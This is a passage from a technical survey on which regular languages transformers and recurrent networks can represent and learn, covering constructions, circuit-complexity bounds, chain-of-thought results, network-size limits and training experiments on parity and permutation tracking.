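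Suppose a string lists eight swaps, each exchanging two of five balls. A network can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, as the NC1 circuits for regular languages do, and find the overall effect in three rounds. In the table, each effect is five digits, which give the new positions of the balls that start in positions 1 to 5, so swapping positions 1 and 2 is 21345.

| Place in the string | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
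|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions swapped | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Effect | 21345 | 13245 | 12435 | 12354 | 32145 | 15342 | 42315 | 12543 |
| Round 1 | | 31245 | | 12534 | | 35142 | | 42513 |
| Round 2 | | | | 51234 | | | | 53412 |
| Round 3 | | | | | | | | 25341 |

In round 2, the effect 31245 sends the first ball to position 3, and 12534 sends a ball in position 3 to position 5, so the combined effect begins with 5. The final effect leaves only the third and fourth balls where they started, so the automaton rejects the string.

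A transformer can carry out round $r$ with a head that attends $2^{r-1}$ places back and copies the effect stored there. A feed-forward network then looks up the composition of the two effects in a finite table. If this is done at every place, not only those filled in above, each place ends up with the effect of all the symbols so far. Doubling the length of the string adds one round.

Liu and colleagues used this method to prove that transformers of depth $O(\log T)$ can simulate any automaton, soluble or not, on $T$ symbols, with vectors of $O(|Q|)$ entries and feed-forward networks of width $O(|Q|^2)$.

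### One block of layers, repeated

Liu and colleagues' construction needs different weights for each input length. It also leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both restrictions for transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision. Their transformer is looped, running the same block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then nine final layers, with the same weights at every input length.

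If the layers can have separate weights, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough for strings of length $n$. By this formula, a network with 32 layers can recognise any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers on strings of up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, but those figures come from using the formula without rounding up the logarithm.

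They also trained transformers on sequences of even permutations of five objects, the group $A_5$, and recorded how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that distance took about 4.8 more layers. According to their fitted line, a 24-layer network reaches about 310 symbols, whereas the construction guarantees only 16. Width helped much less. At six layers, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 extended the distance from about 9 symbols to about 30. The networks trained on sequences of up to 1,024 symbols, so these figures measure what a network of a given depth can learn, not whether it generalises to longer sequences.

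Looping also overcomes the limits of fixed precision. Svete and colleagues proved that transformers with a fixed number of bits per value recognise exactly the languages in AC1 if they have enough blank padding, vectors long enough to distinguish all positions, and about $\log n$ loops. AC1 is the class of languages recognised by circuits of depth proportional to $\log n$ whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs. It contains NC1, and therefore every regular language, including parity.

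### Chain of thought

A language model produces its output one token at a time and reads each token back before producing the next. In chain of thought, it writes intermediate results before its answer. When the task is to simulate an automaton, the natural intermediate results are the automaton's states after each symbol. For example, a model computing the parity of the number of 1s in the string 1101 writes *odd, even, even, odd*.

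At each step, one head reads the last state written, and another reads the next symbol of the string, which is always $n-1$ places back. A feed-forward network then looks up the next state in $\delta$. The layers perform the same computation at every step, and the written states serve as a recurrent network's state would. To track the order of five objects, the model writes one of 120 tokens per step.

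A chain of $n$ steps is enough for a transformer to recognise any regular language on inputs of length $n$. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves this for a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits per value, and vectors of length proportional to $\log n$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also shows that a linear number of steps is enough. The model doesn't have to write every state, because a single pass can compose the transitions for any fixed number of symbols.

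A chain whose length is proportional to $\log n$ is too short to help. If the model generates one of two tokens at each step, there are only $n$ possible chains of $\log_2 n$ steps. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token in a chain is the one the model would generate after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. A larger vocabulary gives more chains, but still only polynomially many, so a polynomial-size circuit of constant depth can still check them all. Transformers with such chains remain in TC0 with log precision, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, and in AC0 with fixed precision, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

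Tracking five objects with log precision therefore takes more than a logarithmic number of steps, if TC0 differs from NC1. The best known upper bound is $n$ steps, which leaves a wide gap. The gap closes for parity with unique hard attention, where *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that the chain must grow in proportion to the input length. This result is not obvious, because although a hard-attention head reads only one position at a time, the other symbols can influence which position it reads, so a few reads could in principle depend on many symbols.

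Chains also change which probabilities a language model can assign. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proved that fixed-precision recurrent language models with a chain are equivalent to probabilistic finite-state automata, including non-deterministic ones. The model can sample the automaton's next state and write it down, and a later step deletes these extra tokens. In the earlier example with strings $ab^nc$, the model would write down which of the two states it chose after the $a$.

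### Why blank tokens are not enough

Adding $n$ blank tokens to the input lengthens the text as much as a chain of $n$ steps does, but it adds no sequential computation. The blanks are known in advance, so the transformer processes them in the same pass as the input. They add working space, but the transformer never takes its own output as input, so with fixed depth it stays in TC0.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, apply this argument to models that have already learned to write chains. If we replace a finished chain with filler, or anything else that doesn't depend on its contents, the model computes the answer in a constant number of passes, so it can be no more accurate than the best constant-depth circuit. They state that on long sequences from $A_5$ such circuits do no better than guessing, which can be true only if TC0 differs from NC1.

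In their experiments, small transformers with a chain solved $A_5$ at every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Networks trained without a chain also failed once the input was too long for their depth, which suggests that the drop was not just the result of removing a chain the networks had been trained to use. Among networks trained to write a fixed number of steps, only those that wrote one step per symbol solved the task.

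### Restoring a recurrent state

A written token carries little information, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. That is more than enough to distinguish 120 arrangements, but several designs from 2026 let a transformer carry forward a whole vector instead.

Researchers have tested these designs on different versions of the five-object task. In the swaps-only version, each symbol swaps two objects or does nothing. In the full version, each symbol can be any of the 120 permutations. Both versions are NC1-complete and have 120 states, but a model must learn 1,320 combinations of state and symbol in the swaps-only version and 14,400 in the full one.

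| Design | Each symbol is | Longest training sequence | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | a swap or nothing | 32 | 97.3% at 256, 55.7% at 512 |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | any permutation | 32 | near chance |
| Progress-aligned recurrence | a swap or nothing | 32 | 99.5% at 256, 95.5% at 512 |
| LIFT, recurrent teacher | one of 12 permutations | 16 | 96% at 32, 65% at 64 |
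| T²MLR | any permutation, plus a lookup | 32 | partial up to 48 |

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) splits eight layers between an encoder, which processes all positions in parallel, and a decoder, which processes them in order. The decoder's final vector for one token feeds into its input for the next. With four decoder layers, the computation has passed through $4t$ layers after $t$ tokens.

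On the swaps-only task with 256 symbols, an ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 0.85%, about chance, while the recurrent design with four decoder layers scored 97.3%. With one decoder layer, the recurrent design was also near chance at that length. One layer was enough for parity, where networks trained on at most 40 bits made no errors at 256. Without the feedback, accuracy on both tasks fell to chance. Updating the feedback only once every four tokens reduced accuracy at length 64 from 100% to 99% on parity and from 100% to 20% on swaps.

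The full version stayed near chance in all variants. Zhang and colleagues trained for only 2,000 steps on this task, so the result doesn't show that no setting of the architecture's weights could solve it.

**Progress-aligned recurrence.** Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, took a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters and made it repeat its middle eight layers. They trained it so that its output after $k$ repetitions gives the arrangement after the first $k$ moves. A sequence of $n$ moves therefore takes $n$ repetitions, far more than the $\log_2 n$ of Merrill and Sabharwal's loop, but each repetition only has to apply one move. The model also rescales its vectors after each repetition to stop their size from drifting.

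The same pretrained model, fine-tuned to write a chain of thought, was perfect at the training lengths but scored 0.8% at 256 and 512 moves. A chain of $n$ steps is enough in theory, but the model did not learn one that worked on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues report that transformers readily learn the step-by-step method if training biases them towards recent tokens.

Wang and colleagues compare their model's 95.5% at 512 moves with the Recurrent Looped Transformer's 55.7%, but the comparison is uneven because the Recurrent Looped Transformer had fewer than 30 million parameters and no pretraining. The 95.5% also comes from running the model for exactly as many repetitions as there are moves. A version that learned when to stop scored 92.9%. In their separate task labelled "S5", the model has to give the contents of only one box, so guessing gives 20%, and high scores on it are not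 evidence about the full version.

**LIFT.** *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes a transformer whose recurrent state is a list of probabilities for the next token. During training, a teacher model supplies these lists for all positions in advance, so the network can train on all positions in parallel. After training, the network feeds back its own lists.

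The experiments used two-layer networks and sequences built from 12 fixed permutations. An ordinary transformer, trained for eight times as many steps, solved only lengths up to 6. With a recurrent teacher, LIFT solved all training lengths and scored 96% at length 32. With a transformer teacher, LIFT solved lengths up to 12, although the teacher was at chance beyond length 8, and LIFT failed beyond the training range. LIFT therefore still requires sequential training, but moves it to the teacher, at least when the network must handle longer sequences.

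**T²MLR** (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds a vector from a deeper layer at one token into an earlier layer at the next. To train in parallel, it approximates the recurrence by running the recurrent layers 16 times over the whole sequence. The test task combines the full version of S5 with retrieval. After each permutation, the network must give the current arrangement and look up a four-letter string for it in a dictionary at the start of the input. A four-layer T²MLR was nearly perfect on sequences of up to 32 permutations, its training range, while an LSTM and a transformer failed to learn the task. Beyond 32, T²MLR got only some of the tokens right. None of these designs has yet tracked arbitrary permutations accurately far beyond its training lengths.

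Tirosh et al. and Cai et al. both state that an ordinary transformer needs at least on the order of $\log n$ layers for this task. The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 implies only that no fixed number of layers is enough, and does not establish how quickly the number must grow with $n$.

### Adding an automaton or a DeltaNet layer

Other designs leave state tracking to a separate component. In Mohri (2026), *Rational Transductors*, that component is a small linear recurrence $h_t = M_{x_t}h_{t-1}$, with one matrix per symbol and typically 4 to 32 numbers in its state. The matrices depend only on the input, so a parallel scan can compute all the states once, and every layer of the transformer receives them. The total depth is $O(L + \log T)$ for $L$ layers and an input of length $T$.

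The recurrence lets the transformer recognise every regular language, provided that the recurrence matrices have a suitable form. One option is to use matrices with non-negative entries whose columns each sum to 1, which include the matrices $T_\sigma$ of every DFA. Another is the Cayley formula $(I + A)(I - A)^{-1}$, where $A$ is skew-symmetric (transposing it reverses its sign). Mohri recommends this form for counting and parity because it preserves the length of the state vector. But a matrix of this form never has an eigenvalue of exactly −1, so it can only approximate a swap or a parity flip.

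*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) completely separates reading events from composing them. A language model with fixed weights reads each event, and an added layer composes the events exactly, so any remaining errors must come from reading. These errors can still add up. If the model misreads one event in a thousand, it reads 1,000 events without a mistake only 37% of the time.

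Some recent open language models, such as Qwen3-Next, alternate Gated DeltaNet layers with attention. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, studies a task that needs both kinds of layer. The model reads $n$ bits and then a position $j$, and must determine whether bit $j$ differs from the parity of the whole string. With a fixed number of bits per value and no chain of thought, one DeltaNet layer can track the parity and two attention layers can retrieve the bit.

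Attention alone would need a chain that grows at least as fast as some power of the input length, and this bound doesn't depend on any conjecture. DeltaNet alone would need at least $n-1$ bits of state, because it can't determine which bit to report until it has read the whole string, and a longer chain can't recover a bit already lost from the state.

The DeltaNet layers in this proof have no negative eigenvalues, so they must rely on rounding to flip the parity. Each bit appears twice in the input so that two updates together can flip the parity. Steifer notes that with negative eigenvalues, one copy of each bit would be enough.

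## How large a network must be for a given language

Minsky's construction uses $|\Sigma||Q|$ threshold units, so an automaton with a million states and two symbols needs two million. Yet 20 units are enough to give each of the million states its own pattern of 0s and 1s. Later constructions use far fewer units, but a counting argument shows that no construction can use only 20 for every automaton of this size.

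### Smaller constructions for any automaton

In 1977 A. K. Dewdney arranged the states in a square grid with about $\sqrt{|Q|}$ rows and columns. His network stores the row and the column of the current state, which takes 2,000 units for a million states. To update the row, it must determine, for each symbol and each row, whether the current state leads to that row. The states that do so form a pattern of cells in the grid, and the network splits this pattern into simple pieces:

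- One unit can test for cells that lie in a single row. It receives weight 1 from that row and from each relevant column, and outputs 1 if the total is 2.
- Three units can test for a set of cells with at most one in each row and column. The row and column of each cell get opposite weights, such as 5 and −5. Two units check that the total is neither above nor below zero, and the third combines their answers.

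A pattern of $N$ cells splits into $\sqrt{N}$ such pieces, up to a constant factor. For a given symbol, each state leads to exactly one of the $\sqrt{|Q|}$ rows, so a pattern has $\sqrt{|Q|}$ cells on average and needs about $|Q|^{1/4}$ pieces. All the rows together therefore need about $|Q|^{3/4}$ pieces per symbol, and including the columns doubles this number.

Piotr Indyk reduced the size further in 1995. He split each state's number into four digits instead of two coordinates, used a different kind of piece, and proved that a suitable numbering of the states always exists.

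| Construction | Order of size | A million states, two symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert\lvert Q\rvert$ | 2,000,000 |
| Dewdney | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert\lvert Q\rvert^{3/4}$ | 63,000 |
| Indyk | $\lvert\Sigma\rvert\sqrt{\lvert Q\rvert}$ | 2,000 |

The last two figures leave out constant factors, which can cancel the reduction in network size for small automata. Dewdney's and Indyk's networks also make several updates per symbol, while Minsky's makes one.

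### Counting automata and networks

A network of a given size can simulate at most as many automata as it has different weight settings. According to Horne and Hush's *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations*, there are at least $(2|Q|)^{|Q|}$ different minimal automata with $|Q|$ states and two input symbols. Distinguishing them takes at least $|Q|\log_2(2|Q|)$ bits, or about 21 million bits for a million states. A network with $D$ units has about $D^2$ weights, so if each weight has $b$ bits, $D^2 b$ must be at least 21 million. With 16-bit weights, most automata of this size therefore need at least about 1,100 units.

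If $b$ grows with $\log|Q|$, the same count gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{|Q|}$, which matches the size of Indyk's construction. Unlimited weights reduce this bound, but not by much. A threshold unit with $D$ inputs can compute at most $2^{D^2}$ different functions, so $D$ units provide at most about $D^3$ bits. The resulting lower bound is of order $(|Q|\log|Q|)^{1/3}$, or about 280 units for a million states. *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (Alon, Dewdney and Ott, 1991) gives this bound.

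Horne and Hush obtain a size of $\sqrt{|Q|}$ without restricting the weights, but they assume that the network feeds back its state through only $\lceil\log_2|Q|\rceil$ units. They leave open whether encoding the state across more units could make the network smaller. They also show that restricting all weights to 1 and −1 increases the size by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log_2|Q|}$, which is 8 for an automaton with 18 quintillion states.

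### Matching probabilities

A language model must also produce the right probabilities, and this requirement can cancel these savings. In the threshold language models of Svete and Cotterell, every next-symbol distribution comes from the same output matrix $E$, which has one column per unit. If the distributions at an automaton's $|Q|$ states are linearly independent, $E$ needs at least $|Q|$ columns, so the network needs at least $|Q|$ units, however compactly it could handle the transitions.

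Svete and Cotterell's abstract gives a bound of order $|\Sigma||Q|$, but this proof establishes only $|Q|$. The proof also requires an alphabet about as large as the set of states, since at most $|\Sigma|+1$ distributions over the $|\Sigma|$ symbols and the end of the string can be linearly independent.

Counting free parameters extends the bound to small alphabets. Each state has $|\Sigma|$ free probabilities, so the automaton has $|\Sigma||Q|$ in total. The matrix $E$ supplies only $|\Sigma|D$ numbers that affect the softmax, and the threshold units can take only finitely many patterns. An exact match therefore requires at least $|Q|$ units for almost every choice of probabilities. With a million states and two symbols, a few thousand units are enough to represent the transitions, but matching the probabilities exactly requires a million. An approximate match may need fewer.

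### Storing a stack of brackets

The counting argument shows that most automata need large networks, but automata with a regular structure can need far fewer units. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies correctly nested brackets of $k$ types with at most $m$ open at once. An automaton for this language has a state for every possible list of open brackets, about $k^m$ in all. For 100,000 types and a depth of 3, that is $10^{15}$ states, and Minsky's construction would need $2 \times 10^{20}$ units. The paper's Elman network needs 300 units and its LSTM needs 150.

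Their networks store the list itself, as a stack with $m$ slots. In the Elman network, an opening bracket moves every entry down one slot and goes into the top slot, while a closing bracket moves every entry up. Each of these shifts is a matrix, but an Elman network has only one matrix $W$ for all symbols. It therefore has two sets of slots, a push copy and a pop copy, and at least one is always empty. $W$ reads both copies and computes both shifts. The input then adds a large negative number to every unit in the copy that does not match the symbol, which sets that copy to 0. On the string ([]) with three slots, the copies contain:

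| Symbol read | Push copy, top slot first | Pop copy, top slot first |
|---|---|---|
| ( | ( – – | – – – |
| [ | [ ( – | – – – |
| ] | – – – | ( – – |
| ) | – – – | – – – |

With one unit per bracket type in each slot, this takes $2mk$ units. Binary codes for the types reduce the number to $6m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - 2m$. An LSTM needs half as many units because its gates can select the slot to write or erase, so it needs no second copy.

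No recurrent network can do much better. The network must distinguish $k^m$ lists, so with $p$ bits per unit it needs at least $(m\log_2 k)/p$ units. In the example, it needs at least 50 one-bit units.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives. For 128 bracket types and a depth of 5, that size is 100 units, while there are about 34 billion possible stacks of five open brackets. After training on 20 million tokens, the networks predicted closing brackets with an error below 0.01% on strings up to twice as long as those in training. These results are for generating the language, and a recogniser must also store whether a mismatch has occurred.

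### Compression without nesting

Nesting is not essential to this saving. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, extend the construction to other deterministic automata that keep at most $m$ symbols in slots. They require that:

- the alphabet splits into $K$ groups, and all symbols in a group rearrange the stored bits by the same linear map;
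- the symbol just read determines which slots to keep, empty or overwrite, whatever they contain;
- a single output matrix followed by softmax gives the right probabilities for every possible content of the slots.

The network then needs at most $Km\lceil\log_2(g+1)\rceil$ units, where $g$ is the number of different symbols a slot can hold. Brackets fall into two groups, opening and closing, so the example with 100,000 types takes 102 units.

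A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, always shifts its slots in the same direction, so $K = 1$. With 100,000 words it has $10^{10}$ states, but 34 units can store the two words. However, the condition on probabilities excludes most trigram models, because a general one can have an unrelated distribution for each of the $10^{10}$ pairs of words, and one matrix acting on 34 bits cannot produce them all. Svete and colleagues prove that without this condition, the number of units needed can grow in proportion to the size of the alphabet instead of its logarithm.

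### Transformers as short descriptions

Because a transformer can look back at the whole input, it can be far smaller than any recurrent network for some languages. Bergsträßer and colleagues measure a recogniser's size as the number of bits in its shortest description. For recurrent networks, the number of bits per value counts in full towards the size, so a network with a short description cannot have very high precision. Their transformers use unique hard attention and no position encodings.

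There is a family of languages $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ such that a transformer of size polynomial in $n$ recognises $L_n$. The smallest fixed-precision recurrent network and the smallest formula of linear temporal logic for $L_n$ both grow exponentially in $n$. The smallest automaton grows doubly exponentially, with at least $2^{2^n}$ states. For formulas and automata the gaps cannot be much wider, because every such transformer has an equivalent formula of at most exponential size and an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size.

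The proof relies on a very large counter. Suppose that a string consists of rows, and each row writes out a binary number with $2^n$ digits. Each digit comes after its own $n$-bit address and before a #. For $n = 1$, the rows count from 0 to 3, with the lowest digit first:

| Row | Part of the string | Digits | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00#10# | 00 | 0 |
| 2 | 01#10# | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 00#11# | 01 | 2 |
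| 4 | 01#11# | 11 | 3 |

A head at each # attends to the previous # and checks that the address has either gone up by one or returned to zero. Another head finds the digit with the same address in the previous row. It scores each position by the number of matching address bits, so only identical addresses get the highest score, and the rightmost rule selects the latest of these. If the string also records the carries, the transformer can check that each row adds 1 to the row before.

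Counting from all 0s to all 1s takes $2^{2^n}$ rows, but the transformer needs only enough heads and layers to compare $n$-bit addresses. In the published proof, the rows encode the run of a Turing machine that counts this way.

If an automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, because a shortest accepting path never visits a state twice. An automaton for $L_n$ therefore needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states. A recurrent network with $D$ values of $p$ bits each has at most $2^{pD}$ states, so $pD$ must be at least $2^n$.

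These results are consistent with transformers recognising fewer regular languages than recurrent networks, because succinctness compares sizes only for languages that both can recognise. Parity has a two-state automaton, but no transformer of this kind, whatever its size, can recognise it.

The counter has little practical importance. For $n = 4$ the shortest accepted string has over 6 million symbols, yet a recurrent network has to remember only the 16 digits of the number in each row. A language of two identical rows shows a gap at more realistic lengths. The same kinds of heads can check it, but a recurrent network must store the whole first row. For $n = 10$ the strings have 24,576 symbols, and the network needs at least 1,024 bits of state. That is only 64 values of 16 bits, but the requirement doubles each time $n$ increases by 1.

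### Checking what a transformer accepts

Short descriptions can be hard to analyse. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether one of their transformers accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them recognise the same language. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For DFAs, both questions can be decided in polynomial time.

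Deciding whether a transformer accepts at least one string is hard because a small transformer can check a written record of a computation that uses exponentially many memory cells. The question can then amount to whether such a computation exists. Testing on short strings does not help, because the transformer for $L_n$ rejects every string shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols, just as a transformer that rejects everything would.

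Deciding whether a recurrent network accepts any string takes only polynomial memory, since a search can try one symbol at a time and store only the current state. This check also appears to be easier for transformers whose heads all look only at earlier positions and break ties to the left, though the best known method can still take exponential time or more. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct soft-attention transformers are, and whether training finds succinct solutions.

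### Lookup tasks

In 2024 Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues compared how large the two architectures must be for lookup tasks. In index lookup, the network reads $n$ symbols followed by a position, and must output the symbol at that position. A recurrent network needs a state proportional to $n$, because it must remember all the symbols until it reads the position. A one-layer transformer needs vectors with only about $\log n$ entries.

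This is possible because each position can be written in binary with −1 in place of 0, so that position 5 (101 in binary) becomes $(1, -1, 1)$. The dot product of this vector with itself is 3, while its dot product with the vector for any other three-bit position is at most 1. A head with large enough weights can therefore put nearly all its attention on the right position.

| Task | Recurrent network | One-layer transformer | Two-layer transformer |
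|---|---|---|---|
| Index lookup | proportional to $n$ | about $\log n$ | about $\log n$ |
| Are two strings equal? | proportional to $n$ | proportional to $n$ | about $\log n$ |
| Brackets of bounded depth | fixed | proportional to $n$ | not part of this comparison |

The lower limits on network size come from communication complexity, which measures how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem when each has part of the input. The first part of a string affects a recurrent network's answer only through the state, and a one-layer transformer's answer only through two sums per head, the numerator and denominator of the attention average. If two people would need to exchange about $n$ bits, the state or the sums must therefore hold about $n$ bits.

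The limit on brackets applies only to a single layer. Bracket strings of bounded depth form a star-free language, so a deeper transformer with rightmost hard attention can recognise them with one fixed set of weights.

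## What networks learn when trained on regular languages

Training often fails to find suitable weights, even for languages that a network with a handful of units could recognise.

### Early experiments

In 2020, Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal trained networks to predict which symbols could legally come next in strings from various formal languages. Recurrent networks fitted parity easily and stayed correct on longer strings, while transformers struggled, as *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* reports.

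In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 20,910 networks and 15 tasks. Each network read an input string followed by blank tokens and had to replace the blanks with an output string. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings 41 to 500, and the main score was the best of ten runs. Recurrent networks did well on the regular tasks. Transformers did poorly on some of them, including parity, although the researchers tried five kinds of position encoding.

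Delétang and colleagues avoided yes-or-no recognition because there is no general recipe for choosing a good finite set of strings outside a language.

### Networks trained as recognisers

Butoi and colleagues found a workable way to generate negative examples. Half are random strings, and half are strings from the language with a few random edits. They trained five-layer networks with about 64,000 parameters on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500.

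The table gives two accuracies for each of the seven regular languages. The first is the average of ten runs in which no string longer than 40 symbols influenced training. The second is the best of 40 runs in which validation strings of up to 80 symbols helped determine when training stopped. Each language's class follows from its smallest automaton.

| Language | Class | Transformer | Elman | LSTM |
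|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 1 | R-trivial | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 |
| Even Pairs | aperiodic | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 |
| $(01)^*$ | aperiodic | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Two bracket types, nested up to three deep | aperiodic | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Parity | soluble | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | soluble | 0.69 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
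| Position on a five-stop circle | soluble | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.93 |

The transformers mastered only the first two languages. For Even Pairs, a transformer only has to look up the first symbol and compare it with the last, because these networks give their answer at the last symbol. It therefore does not need memory of the latest symbol, which an R-trivial automaton cannot provide. The next two languages are star-free, so hard attention can recognise them, but the trained transformers did not. Their mistakes were mostly on strings one or two edits away from the language.

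The last row shows that not every low score is due to the architecture. Each string lists moves around a circle and then states a final position, and the network has to check that the position is right. All three kinds of network reached only 0.93 because they accepted well-formed strings that ended with the wrong position. Larger networks and more training data did not help. Yet Minsky's construction provides weights for this language, and Delétang and colleagues' recurrent networks scored perfectly on a related task where they had to output the final position.

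The training objective made a large difference to how well Elman networks learned parity. When Butoi and colleagues trained them on the yes-or-no label alone, the best run scored 0.54, and the networks did little better on their own training strings. When the networks also had to predict which symbols could come next, the best runs scored 1.00. In this version of parity a string may end only after an odd number of 1s, so the next-symbol labels in effect give the network the automaton's state after every symbol. Transformers trained with the same labels still failed on parity.

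Recurrent networks also have an advantage as language models. In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) generated 2,100 random probabilistic automata, sampled 20,000 strings from each, and trained about 15,000 networks. They measured how far each network's distribution was from the automaton's, and found that recurrent networks were better suited to the task than transformers.

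The average string length and the rank of the automaton's output matrix were two strong predictors of difficulty for both architectures. The output matrix contains the next-symbol scores, and its rank is the number of linearly independent columns. Borenstein and colleagues prove that a network of any architecture needs a state of at least that many numbers to match the automaton exactly. This refines the earlier bound of $|Q|$ units, which applies when all the columns are independent.

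### How much data each network needs

A network that fails on long strings may still be useful if training covers every length it will be given. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many training strings a network needs to handle new strings of the same lengths. The tasks are adding numbers modulo $m$ and composing permutations of five objects.

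One study compared a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer linear recurrence, $h_t = A_{x_t}h_{t-1}$, in which each symbol has its own unrestricted matrix. For each setting, the study searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. This took more than 200,000 runs in total.

The networks learned from one of three signals. Some saw only the final answer. Others had to output the running total beside each symbol as they read it. The rest read the whole input and then wrote out all the running totals, as in a chain of thought. For parity, with lengths spread evenly from 2 to the maximum, the smallest sufficient training sets were:

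| Network | Training signal | Up to 5 symbols | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | final answer | 37 | 549 | not learned |
| Transformer | total beside each symbol | 27 | 313 | 2,000 |
| Transformer | chain | 36 | 198 | 744 |
| LSTM | final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| LSTM | total beside each symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| LSTM | chain | 45 | 692 | 13,400 |
| Linear recurrence | final answer | 6 | 27 | 38 |
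| Linear recurrence | total beside each symbol | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear recurrence | chain | not learned | 511 | not learned |

There are only 2,044 binary strings with 2 to 10 symbols. A transformer trained on final answers needed more than a quarter of them as training examples, while the LSTM needed about 1%.

The best training signal depends on the architecture. To learn sums modulo 5 with up to 20 terms, the transformer needed 1,700 strings when trained to write a chain of running totals after the input, and 2 million when trained to give the total beside each symbol. In a chain, the transformer can use the totals it has already written, whereas it has to compute a total beside a symbol in a single pass through its layers. Recurrent networks do badly with a chain because they start writing only after reading the whole input, so they have to remember all of it. A comparison that used only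 chains would therefore underestimate recurrent networks on a task that suits them.

### One solution for all lengths

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether learning one length helps with others. They trained a separate network for each length $n$ from 2 to $L$ and added up the numbers of strings these needed, $N_n$. They then compared the sum with $N_{\text{joint}}$, the number that a single network needed to learn all the lengths together:

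$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.$$

If the network reuses one solution at every length, $\kappa$ is well above 1. If it learns each length separately, $\kappa$ is about 1.

For sums modulo 5 with up to ten terms, one recurrent network trained on all lengths needed far fewer strings than separate networks for each length put together (a ratio far above 1), except when it had to write chains. One transformer for all lengths needed about as many strings as the separate transformers put together, or more, for every training signal. With a chain, it needed about 3.6 times as many as the nine separate transformers (a ratio of 0.28). The pattern was the same for permutations of five objects.

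A high $\kappa$ was associated with success on longer inputs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformers never scored above 0.04 in any setting at twice their training length. When the training data gave totals beside each symbol, the LSTM and the linear recurrence were perfect or nearly perfect for sums modulo 20 or less. Recurrent networks sometimes failed too. An LSTM trained only on final answers for parity with up to 30 symbols scored 0.02 at 60 symbols.

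The transformers' scores at double length are weaker evidence than the amount of training data they needed. These transformers follow the design of GPT-2, which normally learns a separate vector for each position. If they do the same, positions beyond the training range have untrained vectors, which could be enough to make the answer wrong. The training-set sizes in the table do not have this problem, because training covered all the positions used in those tests.

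### Why parity is hard for transformers to learn

A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of single-symbol changes that would alter its answer. On strings of length $n$, parity always has sensitivity $n$, and checking the first symbol has sensitivity 1. Majority has an average sensitivity proportional to $\sqrt n$, because a single change can alter its answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

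Hahn showed that, without layer normalisation, changing one symbol in a string of length $n$ moves a transformer's final vector by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$. A network that computes parity has to magnify this change, using large weights or layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that, for fixed weights, the magnification required for parity grows with $n$.

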